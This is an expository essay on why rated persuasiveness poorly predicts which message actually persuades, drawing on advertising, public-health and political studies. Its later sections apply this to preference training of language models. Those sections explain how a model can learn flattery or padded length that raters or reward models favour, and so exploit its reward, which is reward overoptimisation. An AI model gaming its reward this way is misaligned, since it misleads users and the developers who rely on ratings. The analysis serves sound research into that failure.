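Someone choosing between two messages will normally run the one with the higher rating. In a 2018 review, Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar at Northwestern University, examined how often that message also changes more minds. He collected 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both ratings and effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of the pairs.

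O'Keefe reported that 58% was not significantly different from chance, but the result was close. Fifty-eight per cent of 151 pairs is 87 or 88. A simple binomial test, which treats the pairs as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for 87 and just over 0.05 for 88, so one or two more correct pairs would have made the result significant at the usual 0.05 level. However, pairs from the same study are not independent. A study of four messages yields six pairs, and each message appears in three of them, so the 151 pairs probably contain less information than the test assumes.

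On the same simple assumptions, the data are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 50% to 66%. Choosing the higher-rated message could therefore be no better than chance, or it could yield the better message about two times in three.

Ratings predicted which message would change minds more accurately when they were further apart. In pairs whose ratings differed by at least the median amount, about a third of a standard deviation, or by a statistically significant margin, the higher-rated message was more persuasive 64% to 67% of the time. The overall figure was 58%, so in the half of pairs with smaller gaps, the ratings must have been right only about half the time. An advertiser can treat a narrow gap as a tie, but preference training favours whichever answer scores higher, however small the difference.

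These figures are far below the 87% that the Advertising Research Foundation reported for liking. But the foundation's five pairs all had a clear winner. O'Keefe's pairs were not selected this way, and many of them may have differed very little in persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, drew on 1,149 studies of 30 choices a writer might make, such as whether to stress gains or losses, or whether to tell a story. The typical difference in persuasiveness was small, a correlation of about 0.10, and the version that worked better on average would not reliably work better in a new study.

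When differences are this small, the worse message will sometimes come out ahead in an experiment by chance. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the better message of a pair is better by that much and 50 people see each one, the worse message will come out ahead in about one experiment in six. Even a perfect rating would then appear to be right only 84% of the time, and an observed success rate of 58% would correspond to a true rate of about 62%. If the real difference were half as large, the true rate would be about 71%. So 58% probably understates how good the ratings are, though it's hard to say by how much without knowing the size of the real differences.

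O'Keefe's other result is harder to explain away. In each of 35 studies, he ranked the messages by average rating and by average effect, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. This message-level correlation counts each message as one case, however many people saw it. The mean was −0.053, which is practically zero. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so it could hide a modest positive relationship, but a strong one should have been detectable across 35 studies.

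Ratings were right in 58% of pairs even though the average correlation was slightly negative, probably because the two figures weight studies differently. The average correlation counts a study of two messages as much as a study of six, though the smaller study supplies only one pair and the larger supplies fifteen. A study of two messages can also only produce a correlation of +1 or −1, so a few small studies can move the average a lot.

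### How both sets of numbers can be true

Dillard and colleagues compared people and found a clear positive correlation: those who rate a message higher than others do also tend to agree with it more. O'Keefe compared messages instead of people and found almost no correlation between a message's average rating and its average effect.

O'Keefe invented a small dataset to show how much rated persuasiveness and changes of mind can differ. In it, twelve people each see one of three messages, and each person has a rating and a measured effect.

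- Message A: (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78)
- Message B: (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80)
- Message C: (48, 52), (58, 62), (68, 72), (78, 82)

Everyone who saw A was affected four points less than expected from their rating, and everyone who saw C was affected four points more. Across the twelve people, the correlation between rating and effect is 0.96, because those who gave high ratings were nearly always affected a lot. The averages for the messages are as follows.

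| Message | Average rating | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 63 |
| B | 65 | 65 |
| C | 63 | 67 |

The messages rank A, B, C by rating and C, B, A by effect, so choosing the highest-rated message would mean choosing the least effective one. The message-level correlation between ratings and effects is −1.00.

The arithmetic shows why this is possible. To calculate a correlation, we take each person's distance from the average rating, multiply it by the same person's distance from the average effect, and add up the results. This total has two parts. Differences between people who saw the same message contribute 1,500. Differences between the averages of the three messages contribute −32, which is negative because the messages with higher ratings have smaller effects. We then divide by the total spread, which is 1,532 for both ratings and effects:

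$$r = \frac{1500 - 32}{1500 + 32} \approx 0.96$$

If the ratings had put the three messages in the right order, with average effects equal to average ratings, the −32 would have become +32 and the correlation would have been 1.00. With the order completely reversed, the correlation is still 0.96. Nearly all of it comes from differences between people, and only a very careful reader would notice the part that comes from the messages.

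Real studies are probably like this too. If the typical difference in effect between two versions of a message, expressed as a correlation, is 0.10, the choice of message accounts for about 1% of the variation in how people respond. Suppose it also accounts for 1% of the variation in ratings, and that the correlation between rating and effect is 0.41 among people who saw the same message. The correlation across everybody would then be about 0.42 if the ratings ranked the messages perfectly and about 0.40 if they ranked them backwards. A correlation of 0.41 is therefore almost no help in deciding whether the ratings rank the messages correctly or backwards.

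This point is arithmetical, so it holds for any variables, however well researchers measure them. O'Keefe (2024), in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, calls the mistake the atomistic fallacy, drawing conclusions about groups from a correlation between individuals. The better-known ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups, as when someone uses average incomes and education levels in the 50 US states to argue that educated people earn more. O'Keefe also distinguishes the mistake from Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation among individuals changes when a researcher looks at subgroups, such as men and women, separately. Here the set of people stays the same, and only the unit the researcher counts changes.

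A positive correlation across people leaves open whether the correlation across messages is positive or negative. It does not make a negative one more likely, and O'Keefe is clear that researchers have to check. Those who have checked for related measures have sometimes found that the two correlations differ. He cites work by Xu in which people who felt more shame had stronger intentions to donate to charity, but a second study, which compared appeals, found no association between arousing shame and intentions to donate.

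Some of the studies that researchers most often cite in support of ratings could not have shown whether higher-rated messages were more effective. In one study of HIV-testing advertisements, every participant saw the same three advertisements and the same booklet, so the effects of different messages could not be compared. Brennan and colleagues showed each smoker one of two advertisements but combined the two groups in their analysis. O'Keefe himself recommended the correlation across people as evidence about messages in his 2018 review, and later used that passage as a particularly clear example of the error.

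The distinction matters for preference training because a reward model is used to rank texts. If a developer found that users who give an assistant higher ratings also learn more from it, that would not show that people learn most from the highest-rated answers.

### Ratings and what people already believed

People who give higher ratings change more, even though ratings don't reliably identify the stronger message. O'Keefe suggests that these people were already about to change. For example, a smoker who has been cutting down and has set a date to quit might find some antismoking advertisements convincing, while a committed smoker thinks the arguments are stupid. If the first smoker has quit six months later and the second hasn't, the researcher will find that ratings predicted quitting, even though the advertisements may have had no effect on either of them.

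Much evidence fits this explanation. Several studies have found that smokers who rate antismoking advertisements higher smoke fewer cigarettes, want more strongly to quit and are more likely to have tried to quit before. The advertisements can't have caused attempts to quit that smokers made before seeing them. Non-smokers rate these messages higher than smokers do. People who have had the HPV vaccine give higher ratings to messages recommending it, and people who drink more often rate beer advertisements as more effective. Weber and colleagues found that people at high risk of using drugs gave low ratings to antidrug messages of every kind.

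People who already think well of a product tend to like its advertisements, much as existing customers sent in many of the Ipana coupons.

O'Keefe offers this as a hypothesis, and says that whether it is right matters less than whether such explanations are possible. It may be only part of the explanation, since a smoker who is half-inclined to quit might both find an advertisement convincing and be moved by it. But the studies that followed smokers over time don't rule the hypothesis out, because it predicts what they found. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to randomise which message people see.

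If ratings reflect people's prior leanings, they may still be useful for deciding whom to address. O'Keefe suggests using them to identify which groups are ready to change and which are likely to resist.

Developers reduce this problem in preference training by asking one person to choose between two texts. A rater who is generous about everything will be generous to both, so the generosity cancels out. But the comparison doesn't correct for a rater who prefers one text because it agrees with what they already think.

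### The replies

The 2018 review drew three replies in the same journal. In one, Noar, Barker and Yzer stressed how much the measures and study designs varied, and called for more research. Their complaint is reasonable, because pooling good and bad questionnaires may make the good ones look worse than they are. But it also applies to the favourable evidence, which pools them in the same way.

Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, argued that the success of such campaigns strengthens the case for using ratings to plan them. Agencies have used ratings in developing some well-known and apparently successful campaigns, including The Real Cost. But nobody knows how these campaigns would have done with the advertisements the agencies rejected. If most competent antismoking advertisements work about equally well, a campaign will succeed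 whichever ones the agency picks, and people will still give the ratings some of the credit.

Cappella (2018), in *Perceived Message Effectiveness Meets the Requirements...*, made the strongest claim in defence of ratings, that they measure persuasiveness reliably, validly and efficiently. Cappella's team also has better evidence than most. Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz showed each participant four antismoking advertisements, drawn at random from a set of 100, then asked about their intentions to quit. They averaged the ratings that a group of people had given each advertisement, rather than relying on each participant's own rating, and these averages predicted individual participants' intentions.

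O'Keefe does not accept this as a test of messages, because each person saw four advertisements before answering, so nobody can tell what effect any one of them had. This objection seems too strong. Chance decided which four advertisements each person saw, so the people who got highly rated ones should have been no keener to quit beforehand than anyone else. If they ended up with stronger intentions to quit, the advertisements are the most likely reason. The study still compares messages, though in sets of four rather than one at a time.

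It is still unclear how useful the ratings would be in practice. Some of the 100 advertisements were probably much weaker than others, so average ratings could be related to effects overall and still do little better than chance at picking the better of two good ones. This would fit with O'Keefe's finding that wide gaps in ratings were more informative than narrow ones.

### A three-week trial of vaping advertisements

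Researchers have since offered a large randomised trial as an answer to O'Keefe. *Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents* (2022) reports its main results, and Ma and colleagues later analysed the ratings. The trial randomly assigned 1,514 Americans aged 13 to 17 who vaped or were open to trying it to one of three groups. One group watched three advertisements from the Real Cost campaign about the health harms of vaping, and another watched three from the same campaign about addiction. The control group watched three neutral videos in which a narrator read out black text on a white screen, on subjects such as how farmers grow the tobacco that supplies the nicotine.

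Each video lasted about 30 seconds. The teenagers watched their three videos once a week for three weeks, and answered questions each time and again a week after the last viewing. The outcome was susceptibility to vaping, the average of their answers, on a four-point scale, to three questions about whether they might vape soon, might vape in the next year, or would accept a vape from a close friend.

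The campaign worked, although the effect was small. At the end, average susceptibility was 2.18 among teenagers who had seen the advertisements and 2.36 in the control group, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. The advertisements also made the teenagers more aware of the risks of vaping and less open to smoking cigarettes.

Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of rating. When they asked how much the videos discouraged the teenagers from vaping, made them worry about it or made it seem a bad idea, the advertisements averaged 3.89 out of 5 and the control videos 2.91. When they asked whether the videos were attention-grabbing, convincing, powerful and so on, the averages were 4.28 and 4.03. The control videos were plain text about subjects like nicotine farming, so their high average on the second set of questions suggests that many of the teenagers were agreeing with whatever statements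 they were given.

The team found that both kinds of rating from the first week predicted susceptibility throughout the trial, but the teenagers' ratings of their own reactions predicted it much better. Beyond trial group and background characteristics, ratings of their own reactions explained a further 14% of the differences in susceptibility between teenagers, compared with 2% for ratings of the videos.

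The team also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. Teenagers' ratings of their own reactions accounted for all of the advertisements' effect on susceptibility, while ratings of the videos accounted for 17% of it. Once the researchers knew how discouraged a teenager had felt in the first week, knowing whether that teenager had seen the advertisements or the control videos did not help predict susceptibility.

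Part of this result may come from asking nearly the same thing twice. A teenager who says that an advertisement has put them off vaping will probably say a few minutes or weeks later that they don't plan to vape. The analysis also didn't adjust for how tempted the teenagers had been to vape before the trial, though it did adjust for age, gender, race, ethnicity, parents' education and whether they had already seen the advertisements. Those who were barely tempted to begin with could have rated the advertisements as very discouraging and stayed barely tempted. Randomisation doesn't solve this, because it determined which videos the teenagers saw but not how they rated them. Ma and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the ratings are a step in the causal process or only a proxy for it.

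For O'Keefe's question, though, the trial's main limitation is that it only shows that ratings can distinguish a professionally made anti-vaping advertisement from a plain video about how people make vaping products. Campaign managers rarely need help telling those apart, and usually have to choose between two advertisements that both look good. The researchers acknowledge that they treated each group's three advertisements as a set and could not examine them individually.

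The trial contains one comparison of the right kind, between the two sets of real advertisements. The teenagers rated the health advertisements significantly higher than the addiction ones, by 0.21 standard deviations on the questions about their own reactions and by 0.14 on the questions about the videos (both differences were statistically significant). Susceptibility at the end was also lower in the health group, but only by 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.445). With roughly 500 teenagers in each group, the data are compatible with anything from the health advertisements being better by about 0.17 standard deviations to their being worse by about 0.07.

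The ratings pointed in the same direction as the outcome in this one comparison, which was too close to call. It adds one pair to O'Keefe's 151, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

### Ratings as a substitute for effects

Researchers still use ratings to judge messages. *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people*, published in March 2026, reports a study in which 147 participants picked the most and least effective messages from a list. A warning that smoking causes several kinds of cancer came first, with 29.9% choosing it as the most effective and 1.4% as the least. Developers use a similar format to collect preferences between AI answers. The tobacco study's format produces a clear ranking of messages by appeal, but young people could agree that the cancer warning is the most effective and still be no more likely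 to quit after reading it than after reading another message.

Researchers now use the same scales to evaluate text and images made by AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* (2025), participants rated AI-made advertisements on five questions adapted from a standard scale, two about their own reactions and three about the advertisement. *Can Algorithms Efficiently Identify Interpretable and Persuasive Message Features?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses machine learning to look for the features that make an argument strong or a message persuasive. Methods like this can search far more features than a person could, so it becomes more important to know whether the scores they learn from measure appeal or effect. An algorithm will find the features associated with whichever one the scores measure.

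Much can depend on this in political advertising. O'Keefe's 2024 article lists a paper by Simchon and colleagues among those that defended the use of ratings by citing correlations across people. Members of the same team used ratings again in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025). They drew political advertisements from a pool of 1,552 that had run on Facebook in the UK, and used a language model to estimate how well each one suited people who were more or less open to new experiences. In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, people rated the advertisements that matched their personality as more persuasive. A pop-up warning that the advertisement seemed tailored to them made no meaningful difference.

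Carrella and colleagues argue that the vaping trial provides evidence against O'Keefe's criticism. But that criticism is about comparing messages with one another, and the trial mainly compared advertisements with a control. They also point out that their scale included attitudes and intentions, such as "Overall, I like this ad" and a question about clicking on the link. O'Keefe did find in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) that attitudes and intentions can be good guides to which message changes behaviour more. The attitudes that matter, though, are those towards what the message recommends, such as a policy or a candidate, whereas liking an advertisement is an attitude towards the advertisement itself.

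The three studies show that people prefer political advertisements written to suit their personality, and that a warning doesn't remove this preference. The "persuasive advantage" in the title is an advantage in ratings. To find out whether tailored advertisements also change more opinions, the team would have had to ask people about the policies or parties afterwards and compare their answers with those of people shown advertisements not tailored to them.

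## Can professionals tell which message will work?

The raters in most of these studies were members of the audience, such as smokers, shoppers and teenagers. Campaigns also employ professionals to predict what will persuade an audience, and their judgement might be better.

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this idea in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They collected 172 messages, each a couple of sentences long, that campaigners had used on 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. According to Yale University's press release, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or none. They then asked everyone's opinion on those issues, which gave 67,215 observations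 for estimating each message's effect.

Next, 1,524 political practitioners made 22,763 predictions of how well the messages had worked, and 21,247 laypeople made 63,442. The practitioners came from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% had worked in politics for more than ten years and 91% had helped to develop messages. Of the practitioners, 72% were Democrats and 11% were Republicans.

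Practitioners and laypeople both predicted barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated how many minds the messages would change, while practitioners were more realistic. Once the researchers accounted for this, practitioners did not predict meaningfully better than laypeople. Knowing that persuasion is hard helps consultants forecast what a campaign will achieve, but it doesn't help them choose a message, because lowering every estimate by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. Highly experienced practitioners and those who considered themselves experts on the issue did no better.

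The practitioners don't seem to share a mistaken theory either. In an interview summarised in Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Broockman explained that the experts' predictions were not consistent with one another. One likely reason is that practitioners learn whether their campaign won, but seldom what any one message contributed.

### Rules of thumb about political advertisements

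Consultants and scholars have many theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) tested these theories on 146 experiments that campaigns had commissioned from the company Swayable during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The experiments covered 617 video advertisements supporting Democratic candidates or attacking Republican ones, and about half a million people took part. Each person watched either an advertisement or a public-service video on a subject such as texting while driving. Most then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers had every experiment of this type in Swayable's archive, so campaigns could not withhold the results of advertisements that had failed.

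Research assistants coded the advertisements for features such as tone, emotion, production quality, who was speaking and how "pushy" the advertisement was. Hewitt and colleagues checked 39 times whether a feature had the same significant effect in different types of election, and found only one case where it did. In that case, pushier advertisements did more to improve people's opinion of the candidate, both in the 2020 presidential race and in the other 2020 races. But pushiness did not consistently predict the effect on voting, and the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy.

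The main features together explained between none and about a third of the variation in effects, depending on the election and the outcome. Explaining a third would be quite useful to a campaign if the same features kept working, but features that predicted success in the 2018 races did not predict it in similar races in 2020. A consultant who correctly learned what worked in one election could therefore be wrong in the next.

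*What Persuades Voters?*, a set of slides about Swayable's 2020 experiments, reports how well Yale students trained by political scientists predicted the effectiveness of advertisements. The correlation between their predictions and the measured effects was 0.1 for candidates in non-presidential races and 0.0 for presidential, issue and get-out-the-vote advertisements. "Experts", the slide's term for the students, is a generous description, and Swayable has a commercial interest in the result because it sells testing as an alternative to such judgement.

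### Why small differences make every judge look poor

These results are less damning than they seem, because most of the advertisements differed very little in their effects. Experiments exaggerate the differences because each estimate contains random error. Hewitt and colleagues removed this error statistically to estimate how much the true effects varied. The first two columns of figures in the table are theirs, in percentage points of support, and the other two are calculated from their results.

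| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects | Average gap between two advertisements | Apparent accuracy of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 81% |
| 2020, except president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 61% |

As with O'Keefe's pairs, even a judge who always knows which of two advertisements is truly better will sometimes disagree with the experiment. The last column gives the probability that they agree. If the true effects and the errors both follow a bell curve, it is

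$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\tau}{s}\right)$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and s is the random error in the result for one advertisement. The table assumes that 700 people see each advertisement, which is close to the average for the presidential experiments. It also assumes that people's answers vary by 25 points on a 100-point scale after allowing for party and similar characteristics (a number invented for this example). That makes s about 0.94 points, nearly three times as large as τ in the presidential race. The experiment is then wrong so often that a perfect judge appears to be right only 61% of the time. To raise this to 90%, about 50,000 people would have to see each advertisement.

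Real judges also make errors. Suppose a consultant's estimate of each advertisement's effect is typically off by one percentage point, which would be impressive. In the same experiments, this consultant would appear right about 74% of the time in 2018 and about 53% of the time in the 2020 presidential race. Someone who saw only the 2020 figure would conclude that the consultant had almost no skill.

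The same problem affects the other tests. On similar assumptions, Swayable's students would have scored a correlation below 0.4 for presidential advertisements even if their predictions had been perfect. Broockman and colleagues had at most about 390 readers per message on average, so their practitioners may be somewhat better than they appear. Random error also shrinks any measured gap between practitioners and laypeople, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large one, and practitioners would need a large advantage to justify relying on their instincts.

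Even if researchers could measure every effect exactly, the consultant would still choose the better of two presidential advertisements only about 60% of the time. Each mistake would reduce the effect by only a few tenths of a percentage point among people who had just watched the advertisement. But the standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect, so advertisements that are 50% more persuasive than average are common. A campaign about to show an advertisement to millions of people therefore has good reason to look for the better one.

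### What a campaign gains from experiments

Hewitt and colleagues estimated how many votes testing advertisements would add for a typical US Senate campaign. They assumed that advertising normally costs $200 per vote gained, that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and that testing costs $2.50 per participant. In their simulations, a campaign did best by spending 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternative advertisements. With a budget of $1 million, this added 1,581 votes to the about 5,000 it would have won by spending everything on airtime. With $5 million, it added 15,197 votes to about 25,000.

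Richer campaigns gain more because they can afford larger tests and then show the winner to more people. For example, 13% of $5 million is enough to make 20 advertisements and show each to 7,000 people, ten times as many as in the table above. The experiment would still often rank two similar advertisements wrongly, but it would usually find one well above average.

The simulations assume that if one advertisement is 50% better than another in a survey, it will also be 50% better on election day. Hewitt and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this. Some advertisements may have a strong effect that fades within days, and a survey taken right after viewing would favour them. But the paper's argument for experiments depends only on advertisements differing in ways that judgement fails to detect, not on the exact number of votes. Four of the paper's eight authors have a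 financial interest in Swayable.

### Forecasts that experts make better

Experts do better in some other studies. Pope (2017) describes an online experiment in which people pressed two keyboard keys as quickly as they could. The researchers asked 208 academics who study decision-making to forecast which incentives would make people work hardest. The academics did fairly well, though by several measures no better than students and other non-experts. This was probably easier than comparing two political messages, since changing what people get for their work is likely to matter more than changing a few sentences.

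*Politicizing mask-wearing* provides better evidence that expertise helps. 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages would affect people's willingness to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the actual effects. However, every group overestimated the effects, so the experts may have been more accurate partly because they expected less of messages in general, as the political practitioners did. Seven messages are also too few to show reliably who is better at ranking them.

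### Judgement, copy tests and a checklist

Only one of these studies, *Predictive Validity of Evidence-Based Persuasion Principles* (Armstrong, Du and colleagues, 2016), compared professional judgement with copy testing. It used 96 pairs of full-page magazine advertisements published in textbooks between 1981 and 2002. The advertisements in each pair were for the same brand and product, and all the products were practical ones that people think about before buying. Gallup & Robinson had measured each advertisement's day-after recall, and the task was to pick the one in each pair that more people had remembered.

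The team compared a checklist with unaided judgement and copy tests. The checklist used 195 principles of persuasion, such as "do not mix rational and emotional appeals in an ad", which Armstrong had drawn from a century of research. People with about an hour of training rated how well each advertisement followed the principles, and the team added up the weighted ratings. For the copy tests, participants imagined that they were looking to buy the product when the advertisement appeared, then said how likely they were to look into the brand or buy it.

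| Method | Individual predictions correct | Combined predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' unaided judgement | 54.1% | 59.0% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 55.4% | 63.9% |
| Checklist of principles | 61.0% | 74.5% |

The three copy-testing procedures were right 62.2%, 50.6% and 58.2% of the time, an average of 57.0% (an earlier abstract gives 59%).

The experts expected to be right 85% of the time but were right about 55% of the time. Most were not very expert, since 128 of the 144 came from an online marketplace for small jobs and said they had worked in advertising for at least a year. The other 16, whom the team recruited as practitioners, did slightly better, at 59.7%, but they are too few to support firm conclusions about the best people in the trade.

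Combining the experts' predictions by majority vote improved accuracy more than expertise did. Individual mistakes partly cancel out in a vote, so a group can be right more often than its typical member. The checklist's 74.5% also combined the ratings of five people, so the fairest comparison is with the experts' combined 63.9%. The checklist still did better, by about 11 percentage points.

Day-after recall, the measure the checklist was tested against, is itself a proxy, and the older evidence on whether it predicts sales is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues note that people might remember a soft-drink advertisement with a friendly polar bear without wanting the drink. They cite a correlation of 0.52 between recall and intention to buy, and calculate that a method that perfectly predicted persuasion would match the recall scores in about 76% of pairs. Their calculation treats both measures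 as either-or outcomes. If recall and intention vary continuously along a bell curve, the same correlation gives about 67%.

The checklist's score is close to the first limit and above the second. Part of that score probably comes from predicting which advertisements are memorable, because a new method, used by raters with an hour's training, is unlikely to predict persuasion almost perfectly. Armstrong and a colleague had also checked 40 of the principles against advertisements from the same series of textbooks. They dropped only one minor principle as a result, but a test on new advertisements, with sales as the outcome, would be more convincing.

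The same limit applies to the copy tests, since the team asked people whether they intended to buy and scored their answers against what other people remembered.

### Experts who rate AI answers

A developer who doubts the judgement of ordinary raters could hire programmers, doctors or lawyers to compare an assistant's answers. The political practitioners' poor results do not show that this would waste money, because the practitioners had to predict strangers' reactions from their own experience alone. A programmer comparing two programs can run them both. In the earlier example of a warm answer that wrongly calls two medicines safe together, a pharmacist can look up the interaction. The answers in that example also differ much more than two competent advertisements do, since one could put the user in hospital.

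Experts have this advantage only if they check the work. A programmer who glances at two programs and picks the tidier one is rating how appealing they look, even if the programmer has better taste than most people. Later experiments show that evaluators can miss many errors even when they check AI answers for correctness.

Judging an answer sometimes still requires predicting how other people will react to it. A doctor may know that two explanations of a treatment are accurate but have to guess which one will persuade a frightened patient to finish the course. Medical training is not enough to tell, and years of seeing patients may help less than the doctor thinks. To find out, the developer would have to give each explanation to a different group of patients and compare how many finish the treatment.

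## What happens when a rating becomes a training target

A copy test may pick the wrong commercial, but it leaves the commercials unchanged. Preference training changes how a language model writes, and it can push the model towards any kind of text that scores well, including kinds that no agency would have thought to test.

Advertising researchers have studied a mild version of this, in which the advertiser makes more commercials to choose from. In 1972 Gross argued that advertisers should spend more on creative work and have several independent agencies compete. O'Connor and colleagues (1996), in *The Value of Competition Among Agencies in Developing Ad Campaigns*, found the case even stronger than Gross had thought, because the effectiveness of real advertisements is quite skewed rather than bell-shaped. Krieger, Lodish and Hu (2016), in *An Integrated Procedure to Pretest and Select Advertising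 Campaigns for TV*, surveyed nine senior marketing executives. The executives' estimates implied that, for a brand with $500 million in sales, testing two campaigns and running the better one would add about $27 million in profit. The researchers concluded that advertisers test too few campaigns, even if their pretests have only modest validity.

This is good advice as long as ratings and sales are correlated, even loosely, across all the campaigns an advertiser might make. Preference training applies the same idea to a far larger set of texts.

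### Choosing the best-rated of many texts

Suppose that ratings have a correlation of 0.25 with merit, and that both follow a bell curve. The higher-rated of two texts is then the better one with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(0.25)}{\pi}\approx 0.58$$

which happens to be how often O'Keefe found that the higher-rated of two messages changed more minds. What happens with more than two texts depends on what else the raters respond to. Let

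$$\text{rating} = 0.25\times\text{merit} + 0.8\times\text{surface appeal} + \text{noise}$$

Surface appeal means anything raters like that is unrelated to merit, such as a warm tone or a tidy layout. The numbers are invented. Ratings, merit and surface appeal each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and merit and surface appeal are independent.

The best-rated of 16 texts is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in rating. Multiplying this by a trait's correlation with the rating gives the expected gain in that trait, which is 1.41 standard deviations for surface appeal and 0.44 for merit. In about a third of cases, the best-rated text has less merit than the average text.

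| Texts to choose from | Winner's rating | Winner's surface appeal | Winner's merit | Winner's merit if the traits trade off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.81 | −0.49 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 3.42 | 1.07 | −0.64 |

When the traits are independent, merit keeps rising as the number of texts grows. Surface appeal rises about three times as fast, but this does no harm if it has nothing to do with merit. A developer would only overestimate the improvement, since most of the rise in ratings comes from surface appeal.

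The last column shows what happens if merit and surface appeal trade off. In an answer of a given length, more caveats leave less room for reassurance, and the truth is often unwelcome. Suppose the two traits have a correlation of −0.5, with enough extra noise to keep the standard deviation of ratings at 1. One more unit of merit still adds 0.25 to a text's rating, but it typically comes with half a unit less surface appeal, which lowers the rating by 0.40. The correlation between rating and merit is therefore −0.15, and the more texts there are to choose from, the less merit the highest-rated one has on average. With these weights, choosing by rating reduces merit once the correlation between the traits falls below about −0.31.

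A developer who compared ratings with merit in a sample of ordinary texts would notice a trade-off like this, but less easily if it affected only the highest-rated texts. For example, an editor can usually make a clumsy draft both clearer and more accurate, and may have to sacrifice one for the other only after making the easy improvements.

### How training spreads a trait

Developers measure how far a model has drifted from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: for each answer that the trained model writes, they take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become, then average over answers. The unit is the nat. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty on drift, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

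$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For any one prompt, the best possible model gives answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimum because the quantity that training maximises equals a constant minus β times the drift from exactly this distribution, so it is largest when that drift is zero. Every answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

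Now take any trait $g$, such as length or friendliness, and write $s = 1/\beta$ for the pressure that training applies. The average of the trait in the trained model is

$$G(s)=\frac{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}\,g(y)}{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}}$$

and differentiating with respect to $s$ gives

$$G'(s)=\mathbb{E}_s[g\,r]-\mathbb{E}_s[g]\,\mathbb{E}_s[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_s(g,r)$$

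As the pressure increases, a trait therefore grows at a rate equal to its covariance with reward among the answers the model would currently give, whatever the reason for that covariance. In the example with independent traits, the covariances stay at 0.25 for merit and 0.8 for surface appeal. With $s = 2$, merit rises by 0.5 and surface appeal by 1.6, and the model drifts by 2 nats.

Traits that an answer either has or lacks can spread quickly. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers flatter the user, the answers are otherwise equally good, and 73% of raters prefer the flattering one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, flattery is worth one point of reward. The trained model flatters the user in 45% of its answers when $s = 2$ and in 86% when $s = 4$, so flattery can become more common among answers than the preference for it is among raters. If the starting model never flattered anyone,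 the covariance would be zero and training would have no flattery to amplify.

A harmless correlate of quality can become a target in the same way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to give points for length itself, even though no rater cares about it. This shortcut works well on ordinary answers, but during training the language model can earn the points by adding words that carry no information. In other experiments, the researchers had seen very long answers where short ones would have been better.

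The covariance can also change sign as the mix of answers changes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers. Two have a probability of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but it gets the highest reward because of a spurious feature. Reward and acceptability are positively correlated at the start, because the better of the two common answers also has the higher reward of the two, so average acceptability at first rises from 0.743 as the penalty weakens. As the penalty weakens further, the third answer becomes dominant and the average falls towards 0.4. The third answer becomes more common than the best one when its reward is higher by more than about 3.2 times β.

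### Reward overoptimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In preference training, the usual name for this is reward overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to predict falls.

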